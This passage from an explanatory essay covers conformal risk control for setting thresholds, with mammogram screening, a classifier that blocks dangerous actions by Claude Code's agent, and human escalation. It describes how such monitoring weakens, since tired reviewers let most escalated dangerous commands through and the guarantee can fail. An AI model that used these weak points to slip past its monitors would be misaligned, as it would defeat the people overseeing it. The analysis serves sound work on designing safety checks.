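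An average guarantee may suit a company that sets thresholds for hundreds of reviewers and cares about total misses. It is less suitable for a hospital that sets one threshold and uses it for years. *IntroConformal* (2026), which filters false claims out of AI models' answers about images, uses a stricter method that keeps the error rate below its limit with a stated probability. It tests each threshold against a limit of 10 per cent, but allowing for the choice among many thresholds weakens the guaranteed limit to 17 per cent. Its general-purpose bound is also poorly suited to rare misses, so certifying a 1 per cent miss rate at 95 per cent confidence would take about 15,000 defects without a miss.

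The rule limits misses, however many false alarms that takes. On the Norwegian mammograms described earlier, the newer software could meet a 10 per cent limit by flagging scores of 8 and above, with a false alarm rate of 31 per cent. A 1 per cent limit would allow only 8 of the 937 cancers to fall below the threshold, but 77 scored between 1 and 7. If those were spread evenly, 11 would have scored 1, so the software would have to flag every examination.

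The number of false alarms for each extra defect caught rises as defects become rarer. If 1 action in 10,000 were dangerous, using only the cautious first stage of Claude Code's classifier would add about 7,800 false alarms for each extra dangerous action caught, based on the error rates given earlier.

How much false alarms matter depends on what happens after a flag. In Claude Code, the agent usually needs just one more attempt after a wrongly blocked action, and Anthropic brings in the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A false alarm in breast screening takes up a radiologist's time or worries the woman being screened. Better scores also reduce the number of false alarms. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025), which takes the threshold rule into account when training a model, reports 23 to 42 per cent fewer false positives on average when outlining growths, for the same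 limits on misses.

The guarantee covers only whether a defect reaches a person. If a reviewer escalated 99 per cent of dangerous commands to people like Anthropic's testers, about 87 per cent would still get through. Lowering the threshold for escalation could let more through, because people would see more prompts, and the testers blocked fewer dangerous commands after they had seen many.

This also breaks the method's condition that a more cautious setting never increases the loss. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) explains that the original rule can fail arbitrarily badly without that condition. It extends the guarantee to some of these cases, provided that the procedure for choosing the threshold is stable. To certify the whole arrangement, an assessor has to measure how many defects the people catch while handling as many escalations as the chosen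 threshold produces.
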